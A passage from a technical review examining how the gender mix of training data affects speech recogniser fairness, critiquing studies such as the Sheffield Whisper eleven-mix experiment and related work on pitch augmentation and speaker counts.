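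They prove one part of this. Take all the inputs with the same correct answer, and compare how women's and men's representations are distributed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$. Now train two versions of the last layer on data with different gender mixes. If $A_g$ and $A'_g$ are their accuracies for group $g$, and $A$ and $A'$ are their overall accuracies, then

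$$|A_g - A'_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |A - A'|$$

A last layer effectively marks out a region of the representation space for each answer, and its accuracy is the probability that a representation lands in the correct region. Women's and men's representations are so similar that the accuracy for either gender is within $\varepsilon$ of the overall accuracy. This holds under both versions, so the result follows.

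The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two answers, and it compares versions that share a fixed representation and differ only in the last layer. A speech recogniser chooses among thousands of text pieces at every step, and fine-tuning often changes all its layers. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the change, so it doesn't show that well-separated groups must be sensitive to the mix. In most of Alloula and colleagues' comparisons outside one small dataset, that limit allowed changes of up to 25 percentage points, far more than the actual changes.

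Their experiments went beyond these assumptions. For each pair of groups, they built eleven fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They ran each mix nine times, using three pre-trained models and three random selections of data. The data were handwritten digits, chest X-rays, images of skin lesions and online comments.

In the digit experiment, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Changing the share of digits above and below 5 affected the results, while changing the share of red and green digits made almost no difference. The pre-trained model also separated the high and low digits about twice as much as the two colours. This makes sense because a model that has learned from a red 3 can recognise a green 3, but learns little from a 3 about what an 8 looks like.

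For the medical images, the effect of gender depended on the task and on how much of the network was fine-tuned. This table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to each group's accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The slope is the change in accuracy, in points, as a group goes from none of the data to all of it.

| Images | Groups | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | +0.1 | +0.4 |
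| Chest X-rays | Portable and fixed scanners | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Random halves | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Women and men | +0.4 | +5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | +2.0 | +12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Random groups | −0.1 | −1.0 |

On chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned entirely on men did almost as well with women as one fine-tuned entirely on women. On skin lesions, the gender mix mattered when the whole network was fine-tuned. The true slope for the random groups should be zero, so their slope of −1.0 on skin lesions suggests that effects of about a point in that dataset could be noise.

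Across the three real datasets, groups that the pre-trained model separated more were generally more sensitive to the mix. To test whether separation was the cause, Alloula and colleagues trained a model on X-rays with a penalty for separating groups. The distance between groups fell by 13 per cent and the sensitivity disappeared, but overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4 to 73.7 per cent. This suggests that separation causes the sensitivity, but the less accurate model may have responded less to the data for other reasons.

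The audit of 19 languages provides the closest evidence from speech. It found a link between Whisper's gender gap and how easily a classifier could infer gender from the model's internal calculations, which is a form of latent separation. But an audit cannot show whether languages with more separation are also more sensitive to the gender mix of the training data.

Alloula and colleagues warn against precise targets. They say a recommendation such as a 35-65 split between women and men would probably be unreliable because of noise, confounders and differences in how informative the examples are.

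### Unequal difficulty

Alloula and colleagues also checked whether the groups with the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning gained most from a larger share of the data. This held for the X-rays and the online comments but not for the skin lesions. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) argue that if the task is harder for one group, that group needs more than half of the training data.

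The first test used artificial data with two groups, called male and female, and two possible diagnoses. Some of the female group's examples were given the wrong diagnosis to make the task harder for that group. With no wrong diagnoses, the gap between the groups was smallest at 50-50. As the number of wrong diagnoses increased, the best mix moved towards a female majority, and the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy.

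That agreement between the two goals probably depends on the kind of difficulty. Random mistakes in labels tend to cancel out as the amount of data grows, so in Rolf and colleagues' formula they would increase the own-group term. Extra data would not reduce a higher error floor. In the worked example, a higher floor pushed the mix with equal errors up to 77 per cent and left the mix with the lowest average error at 53 per cent. Choosing a mix therefore requires knowing whether more recordings would help, as well as which gender is harder to recognise. More examples might make unusual pronunciations easier to recognise, but they might not help with words hidden by background noise.

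Claucich and colleagues then used two collections of real images, with steps of ten percentage points between mixes:

| Task | Group with lower accuracy at 50-50 | Best mix they found |
|---|---|---|
| Finding lung opacity in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Women, slightly | 60% women |
| Recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | Men | 80% men |

In the photographs, a training set with 80 per cent men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points compared with a balanced one and raised overall accuracy slightly. The X-ray result is weaker, because the gap at 50-50 was already small. Alloula and colleagues found that the gender mix had almost no effect with chest X-rays, although they used a different collection and looked for a different condition. If the effect is really that small, 60 per cent may be little better than 50.

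This account has no measure of difficulty separate from the model's performance, so Claucich and colleagues call the task harder for whichever group does worse at 50-50. As they acknowledge, a group might instead do worse because its training examples are less varied. A speech training set, for example, could have equal hours from both genders but fewer individual women. Recording more women might then close the gap without changing the share of hours. A better measure would be how often human experts make mistakes with each group. For speech, one could compare how accurately people transcribe women and men.

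### A case for equal numbers

A more recent paper, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), supports balance under certain conditions. In its model, a designer must use one linear equation to make predictions for two groups. The designer decides how much weight to give each group's errors, then chooses how many examples to collect from each group.

If the same equation would fit both groups fairly well, the best split is usually unequal, with more data from the group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. This is close to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a survey sample among parts of a population.

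The result changes if the groups need very different equations and the designer doesn't know in advance how characteristics are distributed in each group. The shared equation must then be a compromise, and finding the right one requires a good estimate of those distributions for both groups. Mistakes do more harm the further apart the groups' ideal equations are. Under these conditions, the best split moves towards equal numbers, even if the designer cares more about one group.

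Differences between two groups can favour different mixes of training data. More noise in women's data would favour collecting more from women, while a large difference in how sounds relate to words for women and men would favour equal numbers. Fallah and colleagues extend part of the analysis to logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, but a neural network does not have to compromise in the same way, because it can learn to treat high and low voices differently.

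### Other factors linked to gender

These calculations all assume that the gender mix can change without anything else changing. In real datasets, gender is often linked to other factors. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing one factor can unbalance another.

Their example uses abstract variables, but it translates easily to speech. Imagine a collection in which women supply 25 per cent of the recordings. All of the women's recordings are scripted, as are a third of the men's. Scripted speech then makes up exactly half of the collection:

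$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$$

After someone balances the collection by gender, scripted speech makes up two thirds of it:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The balanced set would contain less spontaneous speech, and all of it would still come from men. A recogniser trained on this set might do worse than before on unscripted conversation, and the gender gap there could stay wide even with a 50-50 split.

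Schrouff and colleagues mainly study a stricter kind of balancing, which removes any statistical link between a group and the correct answer. They used causal graphs, diagrams of which factors influence which, to work out when this is enough. In effect, features of the input that reveal the answer must not depend on the group once the answer is known, and features that depend on the group must contain no further information about the answer. Speech probably breaks these conditions, because the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another also depend on the length of the speaker's vocal tract, which is shorter on average in women.

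In one experiment, networks were trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was high or low. A coloured strip on each image gave a misleading clue, because one colour usually appeared with high digits and the other with low ones. Balancing the colours raised accuracy in the worst-recognised group from 38 to 84 per cent. But when the images also contained a green cross whose position gave a second misleading clue, balancing the colours alone left the worst group at 56 per cent.

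Schrouff and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where about half of the women but only 7 per cent of the men are blond. Balancing hair colour and gender together raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 31 to 67 per cent, still well below the overall accuracy of 84 per cent on the same test. Further tests pointed to another factor linked to hair colour, but the researchers could not identify it.

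## The Whisper experiment with eleven gender mixes

ElGhazaly and colleagues at the University of Sheffield fine-tuned the same Whisper model eleven times, each time on a different mix of women's and men's speech, and tested every version on the same recordings. They presented the results at a Berlin workshop in February 2025 and concluded that fairness was best at "specific gender distributions" rather than at a 50-50 split.

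### Eleven training sets of equal size

All the training speech came from LibriSpeech. Each of the eleven sets had 2,671 chapters, the number that women read in the whole LibriSpeech training set. Women's share of the chapters rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points. Men's chapters are slightly longer on average, so women supply about 49.6 per cent of the hours in the 50-50 set.

Each added chapter by a woman replaced one by a man, which kept the amount of training data constant, as in Rolf and colleagues' formula. In the researchers' list of set sizes, men's chapters fall from 2,671 to 2,404 when the first 267 women's chapters are added, and reach zero in the last set. This contradicts the researchers' statement that only the number of women's files changed from set to set.

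ElGhazaly and colleagues do not report how they chose the chapters. They had almost no choice at the two extremes, since the all-women set uses all of the women's chapters and the all-men set uses all but 124 of the men's. The 50-50 set leaves out about half of each gender's chapters, so a different selection could have contained quite different voices.

The researchers used Whisper small because they lacked the computing power for larger versions. They used the full LibriSpeech training set to find good training settings, and settled on 3,000 steps with 16 recordings in each and a learning rate (which controls how far the weights move at each step) of 0.00005. They then used these settings for all eleven mixes.

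Whisper processes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so 3,000 steps of 16 recordings cover at most 400 hours. Each training set contained about 470 hours. Unless the software processed several batches of 16 at once, no version of the model got through its whole training set, and the random order of the recordings determined which ones each version learned from, as well as when.

The test set was the harder "other" portion of LibriSpeech's test recordings. It has 5.34 hours of speech from 17 women and 16 men, or about ten minutes each. Herron and colleagues consider about twice as many speakers necessary to detect even a 10-point difference between two groups. If one of the 16 men had a word error rate (WER) 10 points higher, the average for men would rise by about 0.6 points.

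### Results

ElGhazaly and colleagues trained one model for each mix and report one set of results for each, with no uncertainty ranges or significance tests:

| Women's share of chapters | Women's WER | Men's WER | Overall WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 10.26% | −2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 8.45% | −0.06 points |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 8.88% | +1.47 points |
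| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 8.24% | +0.46 points |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 9.59% | +0.79 points |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 8.72% | −0.78 points |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 8.72% | +0.44 points |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 9.12% | +0.09 points |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 7.58% | +0.19 points |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 9.91% | +0.64 points |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 9.95% | +1.26 points |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 8.56% | +1.89 points |

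Women's and men's WER moved in the same direction in seven of the ten steps from one row to the next. From 60 to 70 per cent women, both fell by about 1.5 points, and from 70 to 80 per cent both rose by more than 2. If the gender mix were driving these results, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions. Something else must have changed between those models, such as which chapters were in the training set or the order in which the model received them.

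Women's WER averaged 8.2 per cent over the three training sets with the fewest women and 8.8 per cent over the three with the most, although ElGhazaly and colleagues write that adding women to the training set generally improved it. The results for men are closer to what theory predicts, with WER averaging 8.8 per cent over the three sets with the most men and 10.1 per cent over the three with the fewest.

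As expected, the gap also grows at every step from 60 to 100 per cent women. Below 60 per cent it is erratic. In theory the curves for women and men cross only once, but here the gap changes sign three times. With 10 per cent women, the model did 1.47 points better with women than with men. The researchers cite this result as evidence that extreme imbalance makes recognition less fair, but a shortage of women's speech should have produced a gap in men's favour.

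### The recommended mix

The training set with no women produced the smallest gap, 0.06 points, followed by the set with 60 per cent women, at 0.09 points. At a typical reading speed of 160 words a minute, each gender's share of the test set is roughly 25,000 words. A gap of 0.09 points is therefore equivalent to about 23 words, about 8 more than the gap for the set with no women.

ElGhazaly and colleagues set the all-men result aside because it did not give the best WER for either gender. They then recommended the 60 per cent set, which had the smallest positive gap, for "the best balance between accuracy and fairness". The same test should have ruled out that set too, because its WER was higher than that of the all-men set for both women (9.07 per cent against 8.48) and men (9.16 against 8.42). It also did worse than the 50-50 set for both genders and ranked eighth of the eleven in overall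 accuracy.

In their discussion, the researchers give 70 per cent women as the example of a mix with optimal performance and fairness. A few sentences later they put the best trade-off at "around 60-70% women", although the models trained on 60 and 70 per cent women differ by 1.54 points in overall WER and the researchers tested no mix in between.

Of the two figures, 70 per cent has much better support. That model had the lowest WER for women, for men and overall, so it also had the lowest worst-group error, and its gap was only 0.19 points. However, its overall WER was 7.58 per cent, compared with 9.12 per cent for the model at 60 and 9.91 per cent for the model at 80. Average error should change little near the best mix. In the worked example with equal floors, it changed by only 0.1 points between 59 and 70 per cent women. A drop of 1.5 points followed by a rise of 2.3 looks more like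 one unusually successful training run than the bottom of a smooth curve, though eleven single runs are too few to tell how much of this is chance.

ElGhazaly and colleagues reasonably weigh accuracy alongside the gap, but the same approach could support a very different recommendation. The set with 20 per cent women had a lower WER than the 50-50 set for both genders, a nearly identical gap, and the second-best overall WER in the table. If the 70 per cent result is evidence against balance, so is the 20 per cent result, which favours using fewer women.

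### Whisper before fine-tuning

ElGhazaly and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning reduced gender bias by up to 97 per cent. The claim depends on Whisper's gap of −2.62 points before fine-tuning, and there are several reasons to doubt that figure.

OpenAI's own result for Whisper small was much better than the Sheffield WER of 10.26 per cent. Radford and colleagues measured 7.6 per cent on the same test set, or 7.2 per cent when the program compared several possible transcripts before choosing one. Formatting could account for much of the difference. Before scoring, OpenAI's researchers converted British spellings to American, expanded contractions, rewrote numbers as digits and removed words such as "um". Skipping such steps raises the WER more for a model without fine-tuning than for a fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning teaches the model the style of the LibriSpeech transcripts.

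The Sheffield row is also inconsistent with the rest of the table. Overall WER is an average of women's and men's WER, weighted by how much of the test material comes from each. The two genders have about equal weight in the fine-tuned models' results. With the same weights, the original model's overall WER would be about 10.4 per cent instead of 10.26, so the team may have scored it differently. *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the same model does better with women on the same test set, by about 0.6 points.

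Even if the original figures are right, they do not show that women's speech in the training set closed the gap. Fine-tuning on men's speech alone cut women's WER by 3.21 points, from 11.69 to 8.48 per cent, but cut men's by only 0.65 points. The model may have learned LibriSpeech's transcript style, or become better at handling the vocabulary and recording conditions of audiobooks.

### Reading difficulty and content

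The irregular results led ElGhazaly and colleagues to look for factors other than gender. They first considered whether some training sets contained harder texts, which people might read less fluently. They scored each chapter with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

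The scores had much the same distribution in every training set. The test chapters were somewhat easier, but that was true for all eleven models.

They also measured how closely the content of each training set resembled that of the test set. For this, software represents each text as a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between vectors $u$ and $v$ is

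$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 if they point in exactly the same direction. Again, the distributions were alike for all the training sets.

These checks make it unlikely that reading difficulty or subject matter caused the jumps in the table. The researchers also conclude that neither factor directly affects WER, but their data cannot support this because both factors hardly varied between training sets. Large samples of chapters from the same collection would be expected to have similar texts.

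### Pitch

ElGhazaly and colleagues favour pitch as the explanation. A voice's fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear a higher rate as a higher pitch. The researchers measured this frequency in samples from each speaker's chapters and compared its range in each training set with its range in the test set. The more balanced sets covered more of the test set's range. The sets with mostly men had fewer high-pitched voices, and those with mostly women had fewer low-pitched ones.

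The model trained on 10 per cent women had a fairly high overall WER, 8.88 per cent, but its errors were mostly with men, who supplied 90 per cent of its training data. Its WER for women was 8.15 per cent, lower than the 50-50 model's. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that the overall WER was high because the model could not handle the higher pitches in the test set.

The paper's other example is the model trained on 90 per cent women, which had the highest overall WER, 9.95 per cent. A shortage of low-pitched voices could explain its poor result for men, but the all-women set had even fewer of those voices, and the model trained on it had a lower WER for both men and women.

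Pitch is also hard to separate from gender in this experiment, because replacing men's chapters with women's adds high-pitched voices and removes low-pitched ones. If the gender mix does not explain the jumps in WER, the pitch range probably does not either.

Evidence from other languages suggests that pitch plays only a small role. In their 19-language audit, Attanasio and colleagues tested whether pitch, loudness and speaking rate could predict the error rate for individual sentences. Together, the three accounted for 3 per cent of the variation on average, and never more than 20 per cent. Pitch did correlate strongly with the gender gap in one case, SeamlessM4T on European Parliament speeches (magnitude 0.83). However, these tests concern the pitch of the test recordings, so they do not show what would happen if a developer changed the pitches in the training data.

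### An experiment with altered voices

In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) trained speech recognisers from scratch on 504 hours of English TED talks, in which women spoke about 30 per cent of the segments. During training, software altered some recordings so that men sounded more like women or women more like men. The words and the number of original speakers stayed the same.

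To change a segment's pitch, the software picked a new median at random, usually close to 250 hertz (vibrations per second) for a female voice or 140 hertz for a male one. It then scaled the whole pitch curve to match. If a man's median was 120 hertz and the new one was 240, every pitch value doubled. When changing a voice to the opposite gender, the software also shifted the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that help to distinguish vowels. It raised them by 20 per cent for a female voice and lowered them by 20 per cent for a male one.

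The researchers compared two ways of choosing what to alter. The "Random" method altered half of all segments and gave each an equal chance of a female or male target. If the target matched the speaker's own gender, only the pitch changed. The share of segments with female voices therefore rose from 30 to 40 per cent:

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

The "Opposite" method turned 30 per cent of women's segments into male voices and 70 per cent of men's into female voices. Fucci and colleagues describe the result as an even split, but these percentages give 70 per cent female voices:

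$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.70$$

They tested the recognisers on two sets of TED talks, one with 27 talks in a wide range of accents and one with 12 talks by mostly American speakers. The table gives the WERs, including those for versions of the Random method with parts removed:

| Training speech | Women, 27 talks | Men, 27 talks | Women, 12 talks | Men, 12 talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
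| Unaltered | 8.51% | 10.79% | 8.72% | 6.59% |
| Random method | 7.67% | 10.50% | 8.10% | 6.62% |
| Opposite method | 7.70% | 10.59% | 8.40% | 7.02% |
| Random, without formant shifts | 7.98% | 10.58% | 8.33% | 6.62% |
| Random, pitch shifts within each gender only | 8.46% | 10.86% | 8.33% | 6.97% |

The Random method reduced women's WER by 0.84 points on the larger test set and 0.62 on the smaller one, both statistically significant. Shifting pitch but not formants reduced it by a little under two thirds as much. This supports part of the pitch explanation, since women's results improved when the training data contained more voices in their pitch range, even without adding any new female speakers.

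Greater variety of pitch did not improve overall accuracy by itself. When the software shifted voices only within the usual pitch range for their own gender, overall accuracy was slightly worse than with unaltered speech on both test sets. Women still gained 0.39 points on the smaller set, but men lost almost as much. Fucci and colleagues also tried an established technique that stretches or compresses all the frequencies in a recording by a random amount, and it raised WER for both genders on both test sets.

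The gains from the Random method also varied with the pitch of the test voice. They were particularly large for men at around 220 hertz and women at 270 to 280 hertz, which are uncommon pitches for their gender. If coverage matters, uncommon voices should benefit most, but the gains were also large at some more ordinary pitches.

The experiment shows little about which gender mix is best. The Opposite method produced more female voices than the Random method, but results for women were no better. The two methods also differ in how they alter voices, so the mix alone may not explain the result. Men's WER on the smaller test set rose significantly with the Opposite method, from 6.59 to 7.02 per cent, which is consistent with a large loss of male voices.

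Fucci and colleagues tried several settings of the Random method on a separate set of talks to choose how many segments to alter. The share of female voices ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across these settings. WER showed no clear trend, staying between 10.89 and 11.21 per cent. It was lowest with 40 per cent female voices, and the settings on either side gave 11.16 and 11.12 per cent.

Better results for women also did not always narrow the gap. On the 12 talks, where the recogniser had done better with men, the Random method narrowed the gap from −2.13 to −1.48 points. On the 27 talks, where it had already done better with women, the method widened the gap from +2.28 to +2.83 points. Judged by the gap alone, the recogniser became less fair on the 27 talks, even though its results improved for women and, slightly, for men.

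Pitch coverage probably matters less when fine-tuning Whisper. The TED recognisers were trained on only 504 hours of talks, while Whisper's far larger pre-training data must have included many high-pitched voices. In the Sheffield experiment, women's WER was 8.48 per cent after fine-tuning on men alone and 8.50 per cent after fine-tuning on equal numbers of chapters by women and men.

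## Other speech models trained on controlled gender mixes

The Sheffield team varied the gender mix only in the last stage of Whisper's training. Other researchers have varied it in all of a recogniser's training data, or in its pre-training data. A few also trained several models at the same mix but on different speakers, which helps to separate the effect of the mix from that of the individual voices.

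### Recognisers trained from scratch

Training from scratch gives the gender mix the most influence, because the recogniser learns from no other speech. In 2021, Garnerin and colleagues followed up their French broadcast study this way, using three training sets of 3,816 LibriSpeech books, with women reading 30, 50 or 70 per cent of them. The sets overlap as much as possible, so the women's books in the 30 per cent set also appear in the other two, as do the men's books in the 70 per cent set. The researchers also trained one recogniser on men only and one on women only, with 2,671 books each.

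The test recordings came from the clean portion of LibriSpeech and consisted of 87 books, 49 read by women and 38 by men. The researchers calculated a WER for each book and averaged the results:

| Women's share of books | Women's WER | Men's WER | Overall WER | Gender gap | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% | −5.6 points | below 0.000001 |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.7% | −2.6 points | 0.003 |
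| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 10.2% | −1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% | −1.3 points | 0.10 |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% | 11.7% | +1.8 points | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the recogniser did equally well with women's and men's books. Garnerin and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, so they counted the gap as significant only at 0 and 30 per cent women. These p-values overstate the certainty because the 87 books came from only 40 readers, and books read by the same person tend to have similar error rates. They also don't show whether the mix changed the gap. That would require testing the difference between two gaps, such as −2.6 and −1.3 points, and the researchers reported no such test.

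Even so, the gap moves in women's favour with every increase in their share, as theory predicts, whereas in the Sheffield experiment it changed sign three times. Women had the higher WER at 50-50, so the errors should become equal at a share above 50 per cent women, and the gap crosses zero between 70 and 100 per cent. Of the three full-size sets, the one with 70 per cent women had the smallest gap, the lowest worst-group error and the lowest overall WER.

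The separate results for each gender fit less well. Women's WER did not improve when the share of women's books rose from 30 to 50 per cent, although this added 763 women's books. Men's WER fell when the share rose from 50 to 70 per cent, although this removed 763 men's books. If the 50-50 set happened to be a poor selection that raised everyone's WER by about a point, that would largely explain both results.

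### Different speakers at the same mix

Garnerin and colleagues had evidence that selections can differ this much. They made two more 50-50 sets by drawing the books at random again:

| 50-50 training set | Women's WER | Men's WER | Overall WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 11.0% | 9.1% | 10.2% | −1.9 points |
| Second draw | 10.2% | 8.14% | 9.31% | −2.1 points |
| Third draw | 8.31% | 6.80% | 7.65% | −1.5 points |

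The overall WERs of these three sets span about 2.5 points, twice the range across the 30, 50 and 70 per cent sets. The difference between the second and third draws was statistically significant (p = 0.003), while the overall differences between the three mixes were not (p = 0.14). The third draw also had a much lower WER than the set with 70 per cent women, so 50-50 would have looked like the most accurate mix if the main experiment had used that draw.

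Garnerin and colleagues concluded that the individual speakers matter more than the gender mix, and they questioned whether gender is a useful category for this kind of analysis. Their results support that conclusion for total errors, but less strongly for the gap between women's and men's error rates, because a poor selection of speakers raised both rates together. The gap varied by only about half a point across the three 50-50 sets, but it changed by 1.3 points when the share of women rose from 30 to 70 per cent. Three sets are too few to measure the variation properly, but the mix may well have affected the gap. The researchers themselves wrote that more women's speech seemed to narrow it without reducing overall accuracy.

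Training on the smaller sets may also have gone badly. The same kind of recogniser had a WER of 4.2 per cent on these test books after training on all 5,466 LibriSpeech books. The 3,816-book sets contain 70 per cent as many books, but recognisers trained on them had about twice the WER. In the formula for a group's error with an exponent of 0.5, losing 30 per cent of the data would raise the reducible part of the error by only about 20 per cent. Unreliable training on the smaller sets could explain some of the difference between draws, although changing only the training seed had no significant effect.

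### What each gender's speech adds

The single-gender recognisers help to show how much recordings of one gender improve recognition of the other. The women-only and 70 per cent sets both contain all 2,671 books read by women in LibriSpeech's training data, and the 70 per cent set adds 1,145 read by men. With those extra books, WER fell from 12.7 to 8.3 per cent for men and from 10.9 to 9.6 per cent for women. The formula's own-group and all-data terms predict this pattern.

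Fucci and colleagues note that developers of earlier kinds of recogniser often built a separate model for each gender, so that each model had less variation to handle. In Garnerin and colleagues' experiment, separate models would have served both genders worse than a shared one. Women did better with the 70 per cent set than with the women-only set, and men did better with the 30 per cent set than with the men-only set. However, the shared recognisers had more training data in total, so the comparison reflects the amount of data as well as the gender mix.

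*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews the literature and reports that a skew towards women does not worsen recognition of men's speech unless all the training speech comes from women. Garnerin and colleagues' results fit that description, since men's WER was 8.3 per cent whether women made up 30 or 70 per cent of the training data. The Whisper results do not fit it, because men's WER was more than a point higher with 80 and 90 per cent women than with 50.

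The altered voices in Fucci and colleagues' experiment provide another comparison at a fixed mix. Before choosing the final version of the "Opposite" method, which turns some women's voices into men's and some men's into women's, they tried five settings on a separate set of talks. The share of female voices in this table follows from the percentages altered and the original 30 per cent:

| Women's segments altered | Men's segments altered | Resulting share of female voices | Overall WER |
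|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 11.08% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 11.30% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 11.36% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 10.92% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 11.91% |

The best and worst settings both produced 70 per cent female voices, but the software altered 58 per cent of the segments in the best setting and all of them in the worst. In this experiment, the amount of alteration mattered more than the resulting mix. Artificial changes to a voice probably leave traces that make it less useful for training.

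### Fine-tuning and the number of speakers

The number of speakers in a training set can also matter. Maison and Estève (2023), in *Some voices are too common*, controlled for this by fine-tuning a large French wav2vec 2.0 model separately on three sets from Common Voice, each with 598 speakers and 50,000 utterances, or about 71 hours. One set was all men, one was half women and one was all women. For comparison, they used random samples of the same size from the whole training collection. These samples contain far more speakers but relatively few women. Only 15 per cent of the collection's gender-labelled utterances come from women.

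| Fine-tuning set | Speakers | Women's WER | Men's WER | Overall WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 598 | 17.7% | 14.7% | 14.1% | −3.0 points |
| Half women | 598 | 17.0% | 14.6% | 14.0% | −2.4 points |
| All women | 598 | 16.9% | 15.3% | 14.4% | −1.6 points |
| Random sample | about 5,300 | 16.3% | 14.3% | 13.7% | −2.0 points |

The overall figures are lower than those for either gender because many test speakers did not give their gender, and the recognisers did better on those speakers.

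Among the three sets with 598 speakers, the all-women set had the smallest gap. But compared with the half-women set, it lowered women's WER by only 0.1 points and raised men's by 0.7, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because men's results got worse. Going from no women to half women cut women's WER by 0.7 points without raising men's. Each gender got almost all the benefit of its own data when it made up half the set, which favours balance if the aim is accuracy for both.

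Training on the random sample gave better results than training on any of the three sets, even for women. Women's WER was 0.6 points lower than with the all-women set, which contained far more women's speech. This is probably because the random sample had more speakers. Maison and Estève then kept the number of utterances at 50,000 while varying the number of speakers from 2 to 6,756, and WER fell as the number of speakers rose. Using every speaker in the training collection lowered overall WER to 13.4 per cent, and adding people from another part of Common Voice, for a total of 9,500 speakers, lowered it to 13.3 per cent. Training on these larger groups of speakers gave better results than the random sample for every demographic group in the study.

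Maison and Estève recommend building a fair fine-tuning set by maximising the number of speakers before considering their demographic mix. This partly answers whether developers should balance a dataset by speakers or by hours. However, the result comes from one pre-trained model and from sentences read by volunteers. The volunteers' microphones and rooms also vary, so part of the benefit of adding speakers may come from more varied recording conditions.

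None of the fine-tuning sets removed men's advantage. Maison and Estève blame the original model, whose pre-training data contained more speech from men.

### Fine-tuning Whisper on Fair-Speech

In November 2025, nine months after presenting the eleven-mix experiment, ElGhazaly and colleagues published a second study of Whisper small, this time fine-tuned on Fair-Speech. Women supplied 11,537 of the 21,176 training utterances, or 54 per cent. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the full training set and another on a subset with equal amounts from each gender. They did not test the mix of 60 to 70 per cent women that they had recommended in the earlier study.

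They tested the models on held-out Fair-Speech recordings and on three outside collections: the harder portion of LibriSpeech's test set, EdAcc and CognoSpeak. EdAcc consists of video calls between friends with a wide range of English accents. CognoSpeak contains recordings of people answering questions from a computerised interviewer that screens for memory problems. The CognoSpeak test used 60 participants, 40 of whom had mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

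| Test set | Gender gap, 54% women | Gender gap, 50% women | Men's WER, 54% women | Men's WER, 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | +3.17 points | +4.43 points | 8.39% | 10.14% |
| LibriSpeech | +0.52 points | +0.83 points | 13.09% | 8.78% |
| EdAcc | +1.77 points | +2.80 points | 40.83% | 29.13% |
| CognoSpeak | −1.36 points | +0.96 points | 42.23% | 17.54% |

The balanced set produced the larger gender gap on Fair-Speech, LibriSpeech and EdAcc. But it gave much lower error rates for both genders on all three outside collections, and more than halved them on CognoSpeak. ElGhazaly and colleagues concluded that balancing helped most consistently across different kinds of speech.

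That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two models also had different training settings. The researchers chose each model's settings by its results on a held-out part of Fair-Speech. The learning rate was 0.00001 for the model trained on the full set and 0.0000001, a hundred times smaller, for the balanced one. Fine-tuning at such a low rate changes Whisper very little, so the balanced model may have done better on outside recordings simply because it stayed closer to the original.

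Three other models from the same study support this explanation. For these, the researchers used software to produce copies of the training recordings in voices of the opposite gender. One model trained on the copies as extra data. The other two used a contrastive penalty, an addition to the training objective that makes the network represent the same sentence similarly in a woman's voice and a man's. They differed in how much weight the penalty had, and also in their learning rates. Each cell gives women's WER and then men's:

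| Model | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | – | 7.06 / 15.23 | 7.31 / 7.91 | 29.11 / 31.34 | 20.08 / 21.14 |
| Full set, 54% women | 0.00001 | 5.22 / 8.39 | 12.57 / 13.09 | 39.06 / 40.83 | 43.59 / 42.23 |
| Contrastive, low weight | 0.00001 | 5.24 / 9.31 | 11.18 / 12.40 | 36.82 / 37.67 | 46.26 / 43.11 |
| Balanced subset | 0.0000001 | 5.71 / 10.14 | 7.95 / 8.78 | 26.33 / 29.13 | 16.58 / 17.54 |
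| Extra converted voices | 0.0000001 | 5.45 / 9.90 | 8.41 / 9.31 | 26.80 / 29.48 | 17.60 / 18.65 |
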